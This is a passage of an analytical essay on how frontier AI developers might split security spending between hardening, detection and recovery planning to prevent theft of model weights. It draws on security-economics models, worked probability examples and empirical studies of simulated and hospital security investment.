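Hardening reduces the chance of theft, and so does detection if staff stop the intruder before the copy is complete. Both therefore count as self-protection, and only recovery planning counts as self-insurance.

Because the expected loss is the chance of theft multiplied by the harm, self-protection and self-insurance are substitutes. If a theft would cause $1 billion of harm, each percentage point off the chance of theft saves $10 million on average. A recovery plan that halved the harm would cut that saving to $5 million and weaken the case for hardening. But a plan for stolen weights can achieve much less. If it reduces the harm by 5%, each point still saves $9.5 million. Hardening also makes recovery less valuable, because cutting the chance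 of theft from 20% to 10% lowers the average value of the 5% plan from $10 million to $5 million.

Ihori and McGuire found a way for self-insurance to crowd out protection completely. In their model, a country's welfare is

W = p × U(good year) + (1 − p) × U(bad year)

where p is the chance of a good year and U measures how well off people are. Suppose one agency builds dikes and another stores food. If the stores are so large that a flood year is as good as a dry one, the dike agency sees no benefit in raising p and stops building. It overlooks the savings on food. When floods come every second year, each pound of food for the flood costs a pound in the dry year. When they come every sixth year, it costs only a fifth of a pound in each of the five dry years.

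This extreme result can't apply to model weights, because no recovery plan makes a theft harmless. Cook and Graham extended Ehrlich and Becker's theory to irreplaceable possessions, which a rational owner typically does not insure in full because money cannot replace them. Exclusive possession of a frontier model is similar. A developer could still make the dike agency's mistake. If the hardening and detection teams have separate budgets, the hardening team may get no credit for the false leads it spares the analysts, and so may do too little hardening.

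### A worked example

Hardening and detection both reduce the chance of theft, so the choice between them depends on how they combine:

chance of theft = chance of entry × chance of going unnoticed until the copy is complete

"Going unnoticed" here includes cases where an alarm sounds but nobody acts on it in time, since the thief gets the weights either way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting in during a year and then a 55% chance of finishing the copy unnoticed. The chance of theft is about 27%. Cutting the chance of entry by ten percentage points lowers the chance of theft by 5.5 points, and cutting the chance of going unnoticed by ten points lowers it by 5 points. If hardening had already reduced the chance of entry to 10%, the same improvement in detection would lower the chance of theft by only one point. Hardening and detection are substitutes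 in this sense, because improving one reduces how many points the other can take off the risk. But halving either chance still halves the risk, however small the other is.

An egress limit raises T, the number of days the copy takes, which lowers the second factor, (1 − d)ᵀ, where d is the daily chance of catching the intruder. The table starts from a chance of entry that is still 50% and a d of 1%, then compares halving the chance of entry with doubling d.

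| Time to copy | Chance of going unnoticed | Chance of theft | With entry halved | With daily detection doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 94% | 47% | 24% | 44% |
| 60 days | 55% | 27% | 14% | 15% |
| 365 days | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

When the copy takes six days, hardening helps much more than better detection, because the intruder finishes before better detection has had much time to work. The two help about equally at 60 days, and detection helps more beyond about 68 days. Tightening the egress limit can therefore change which improvement is better, even if nothing else about the attacker or the defences changes.

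Tightening an egress limit first increases the value of detection and then reduces it. When the copy takes six days, doubling detection gains about 3 percentage points. That gain rises to about 12 points when the copy takes 60 days, then falls to about 1 point when it takes a year, because the limit has already removed most of the risk.

Suppose the copy takes six days and the developer has $20 million to spend. Hardening that halves the chance of entry costs $20 million. Doubling detection costs $10 million, as does an egress limit that slows the copy to 60 days. The developer can buy each measure only once. Spending the money on hardening would leave a 24% chance of theft, while spending it on the limit and better detection would leave 15%, so hardening would crowd out the better package. With $40 million, the developer could buy all three measures and reduce the chance to about 7%, and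 hardening would no longer crowd out the others.

The best package depends on prices as well as probabilities. If halving the chance of entry cost only $10 million, hardening and the egress limit together would leave 14%, slightly less than the egress limit and detection would. The best package includes the egress limit at either price.

The example treats the two factors as independent, which overstates the benefit of hardening. Barriers stop clumsy intruders more often than skilled ones, so those who still get in tend to be better at hiding. Suppose that after the hardening, the daily chance of catching the remaining intruders is only 0.5%. If copying takes 60 days, the chance of theft would then be about 19% instead of 14%.

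### When an alarm makes it sensible to loosen a barrier

Some theoretical work suggests that detection can crowd out prevention, the opposite of what critics of prevention-first security fear. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, model a company that can install a firewall, an intrusion detection system or both. The firewall blocks outsiders who look suspicious. The detection system only raises alarms, which staff then have to investigate at a cost to the company.

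Both tools make mistakes, and a stricter setting catches more intruders but also troubles more legitimate users. The model describes this trade-off as

detection rate = (false-alarm rate)ʳ

where r is between 0 and 1 and a lower r means a better tool. Someone who gains access compares the benefit of hacking, μ, with the penalty if caught, β. Hacking stops being worthwhile once the detection rate reaches μ/β. In the authors' numerical example μ is 8 and β is 10, so the system has to catch 80% of hackers to deter them.

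With those numbers, the best setting for a firewall on its own stops 55% of illegitimate outsiders and wrongly blocks about 13% of legitimate ones. Once the company has a detection system behind the firewall, the best setting stops only 49% and wrongly blocks just under 10%. The company can admit more people because the threat of getting caught keeps most of them honest. But adding a firewall doesn't change the best setting for the detection system, because the firewall does not deter people who have already got past it.

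Whether a well-configured firewall and detection system are complements or substitutes depends on what the company would do without them. They are substitutes if it would let all outsiders in, and can be complements only if it would shut outsiders out. If they are poorly configured, they can conflict, so that each is worth having alone but the two together are worth less than one. This happens when the alarms already deter hackers and the firewall mostly turns away legitimate users.

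The deterrence in this model fits employees and contractors much better than foreign intelligence officers, who face little risk of punishment. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that detection is worth less where penalties are hard to enforce. The model also assumes that a company can recover part of the damage after catching a hacker. With stolen weights, it can recover almost all of the damage if it catches the hacker before the copy is complete, but almost none afterwards. A developer should therefore be wary of treating good detection as a reason to loosen its preventive controls.

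In the model, organisations that gain little from outside access, such as the military, do best by shutting outsiders out and using detection against insiders. An SL5 facility for unreleased AI models would look much like this.

### How large the budget should be, and when to wait

So far the budget has been fixed, but a company can also choose how much to spend in total. In the best-known model of that choice, by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, a company keeps spending until the last dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss. The net benefit of spending z is

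[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security spending, and S(z, v) is that chance after spending z. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks.

One possible curve for S is v/(αz + 1)ᵝ, where α and β describe how productive the spending is. If α is 0.00001, β is 1, L is $400,000 and v is 100%, the best amount to spend is $100,000, which halves the chance of a successful attack. Another $100,000 would lower the chance only from 50% to 33%, reducing the expected loss by about $67,000. For this family of curves and one other, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without any spending.

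If a theft of weights had a 20% chance and would cost the developer $1 billion, that ceiling would be about $74 million. It would be a poor guide, though, because Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. Other plausible curves can also justify spending almost the whole expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assume that security comes in small increments with no extra fixed costs, but an SL5 facility might cost tens of billions of dollars before it protected anything.

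The second family of curves offers some support for assume breach. It describes highly vulnerable information that is very expensive to protect. With α and L as before, no extra spending is worthwhile once the chance of a successful attack exceeds about 70%. If a state is almost certain to get into a developer's office network, spending a modest sum on hardening that network may therefore achieve little against the state. Spending the same sum on separating the weights from that network might do more.

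The model also counts only the company's own losses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* and similar work mainly address harm to others, such as attacks that use a stolen model. A developer that ignores this harm will set its total security budget too low, and hardening and detection will compete for money when there should have been enough for both. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* examines a related problem in computer networks, where protection benefits everyone but self-insurance benefits only the person who pays for it. With stolen weights, even recovery planning mostly benefits others, because its main use is to warn them. A company therefore has a weak financial incentive to pay for either protection or recovery planning.

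A company may also save money by waiting to see where attackers strike. In the iterated weakest link model, the attacker knows the cheapest way in and the defender does not. In each round, the defender decides which routes to close, and the attacker takes the cheapest one left. Card fraud in Britain shifted in this way after chip cards made shop payments and cash machines safer. Criminals used cloned cards at foreign machines and turned to payments made without the physical card.

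Suppose a company has ten possible weak points, each costing $1 million to fix, and attackers will give up once the three that are cheapest to attack are closed. Fixing all ten in advance costs $10 million. If each attack does $500,000 of damage, fixing a weak point after each of three attacks costs $4.5 million, including the damage. Waiting is rational here because each attack does little damage and the defender learns from it which weak point to fix.

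Weight theft meets neither condition. One successful attack could cost far more than fixing every weakness, and the developer may never notice it. Waiting makes more sense for systems whose loss would do little harm, provided they don't give access to the weights. A developer can also learn about weak routes without a real theft, as OpenAI did from Hacktron.

### A simulation game and a study of hospitals

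Experiments and company records could show whether managers neglect detection when they spend on prevention. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) describes the closest experiment, a game in which players ran a company for five simulated years. Each year they could spend up to 5% of the IT budget on each of prevention, detection and response. This spending reduced profits immediately, but each capability took time to build, and five attacks threatened profits later.

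The players were 38 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in IT and cybersecurity, and 29 master's students with none. Both groups played for ten minutes with attacks at fixed times and then for ten minutes with attacks at random times, completing 1,479 runs in total. The professionals' best profits did not differ significantly from the students' in either version.

Professionals who played more rounds tended to earn higher profits, with correlations of 0.35 in the first version and 0.32 in the second. Jalali takes this as evidence that they learned to invest before attacks. The students' correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34, but Jalali did not count them as significant, possibly because there were fewer students. There is therefore little reason here to think that professionals learn faster.

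The game is weaker evidence on crowding out. Players who bought only prevention did badly, but the rules guaranteed this, because some attacks always got through and affected systems could not recover without detection and response. The game also had no fixed security budget, so players could raise all three kinds of spending at once and pay for it out of profits. Jalali's results also compare profits rather than how players divided their spending.

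Experienced managers did no better than beginners in a game that rewarded building capabilities before they were needed. A developer that waits until its hardening is complete to hire a detection team may find that the team takes longer than expected to become useful.

*How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) describes the largest study of real organisations, in which Johnson and a colleague compared the security investments and breaches of 2,386 American hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested proactively had fewer security failures than those that invested in response to a breach. After accounting for the costs of disclosing breaches and running security programmes, Johnson concluded that proactive investment was also more cost-effective.

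*Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a university seminar's notes on the study, says the data run from 2005 to 2009 and were analysed with a Cox proportional hazards model. The model estimates how a characteristic, such as early investment, changes the rate at which organisations suffer an event. The notes define "proactive" spending as spending before an incident. By that definition, a hospital that bought an alarm system before its first breach would be proactive, and one that bought a firewall afterwards would be reactive. The result therefore supports investing early, but it does not show that prevention works better than detection.

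It also cannot prove that early investment caused the difference. Well-managed hospitals may invest early and also have fewer breaches for other reasons, such as better training. Hospitals can report only the breaches they discover, so poor detection might make a hospital look safer than it is.

The same problem can keep a company from noticing crowding out. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organisations that build up their incident response only after incidents become frequent, severe or expensive. This policy delays the build-up and creates a feedback loop that keeps managers from seeing the risks. A detection team that loses half its staff may report fewer intrusions, and managers may take the drop as proof that the cut did no harm.

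Spending figures can also mislead. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), who also studied hospitals, argue that some organisations adopt security practices mainly as a symbol, and that this affects how much they gain from the investment. An expensive alarm system that nobody watches would still be recorded as detection spending. Breaking spending down into salaries, software and outside services would not reveal crowding out either, because the same engineer may both tighten access rules and investigate alerts. To detect crowding out, researchers would need several years of figures from the same companies, with spending sorted by purpose.

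### Money, specialists and patience at AI developers

These findings apply only partly to frontier developers. A hospital can repair its systems and keep treating patients after a breach, and in Jalali's game affected systems return to normal once someone fixes them. But the loss of a model's weights is permanent, so early investment matters more for a developer than for a hospital, and late detection is less useful.

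The attackers also differ. Many criminals move on when one company is hard to break into. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu cite modelling by Cremonini and Nizovtsev in which this makes each security measure more effective for the company that adopts it. A state that wants a frontier model has only a few developers to choose from and can attack all of them. If one developer's hardening sends the attacker to a competitor, that developer benefits, but the attacker may still steal a model of similar ability.

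Lack of money is less likely to make hardening crowd out detection and recovery at a frontier developer than at a hospital, at least for the cheaper measures. Ten extra on-call specialists, at an assumed $1 million a year each, would cost about an eighth of GPT-4's reported training bill. A recovery plan and regular exercises would cost less. A company that can pay for frontier training runs can afford these as well as hardening. Only the largest projects, such as a full SL5 facility, are expensive enough to force a serious trade-off.

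Specialists are hard to hire quickly, so hardening can take them away from detection, though how much depends on the kind of hardening. Designing chips, building shielded rooms and vetting staff need different people from reading logs, but dividing networks and setting up access checks may need the same infrastructure engineers who install monitoring. Software hardening is therefore more likely than physical hardening to crowd out detection.

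AI is easing this shortage in both hardening and incident response, by writing security proofs and analysing intrusions. The shortage then moves to people who can decide what to prove, judge whether an alarm is real and stop an important training run. Those decisions need senior staff, and both kinds of work take up their time.

Researchers' tolerance for delay may be the tightest limit on security, because strict isolation and false alarms both slow their work. If security rules take up 5% of the time of 1,000 researchers, the developer loses the equivalent of 50 full-time researchers. Managers who have accepted that loss for isolation may refuse to let an automatic monitor stop experiments as well. More money would not easily solve this, because competitors are trying to release better models at the same time.

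But good hardening can also put less strain on employees' patience, because the security team has fewer reasons to interrupt them when fewer intruders get in. An egress limit could also give a developer more time to check an alert and dismiss false alarms before pausing any work, because an intruder could take little data in an extra hour.

None of the Anthropic and OpenAI disclosures discussed earlier is direct evidence of crowding out. Lists of controls like those compared in the previous section show which protections a company has, but not what it gave up for them. Direct evidence would be budgets or working hours for each kind of protection before and after a large hardening project, or an internal account of a monitoring project that lost its engineers to hardening work.

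There is little indirect evidence that hardening is displacing detection. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its isolation and expanded its monitoring in the same period. But an incident like this can increase the whole security budget, so it is weak evidence about years without one. Anthropic's deadline for its main monitoring goal is six months before the one for its main hardening goal, though the order may reflect how long each takes rather than the company's priorities.

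Anthropic's work on isolated networks comes closer to showing a trade-off, but between two kinds of hardening, because its prototypes progressed faster than the physical security needed to match them. Anthropic also decided to measure the lost productivity, which suggests that it treats researchers' time as a serious constraint.

Of hardening, detection and recovery, recovery planning is the most likely to be neglected. Lack of attention is a more plausible cause than lack of money, because a security chief gets no credit for a recovery plan under RAND's security levels.
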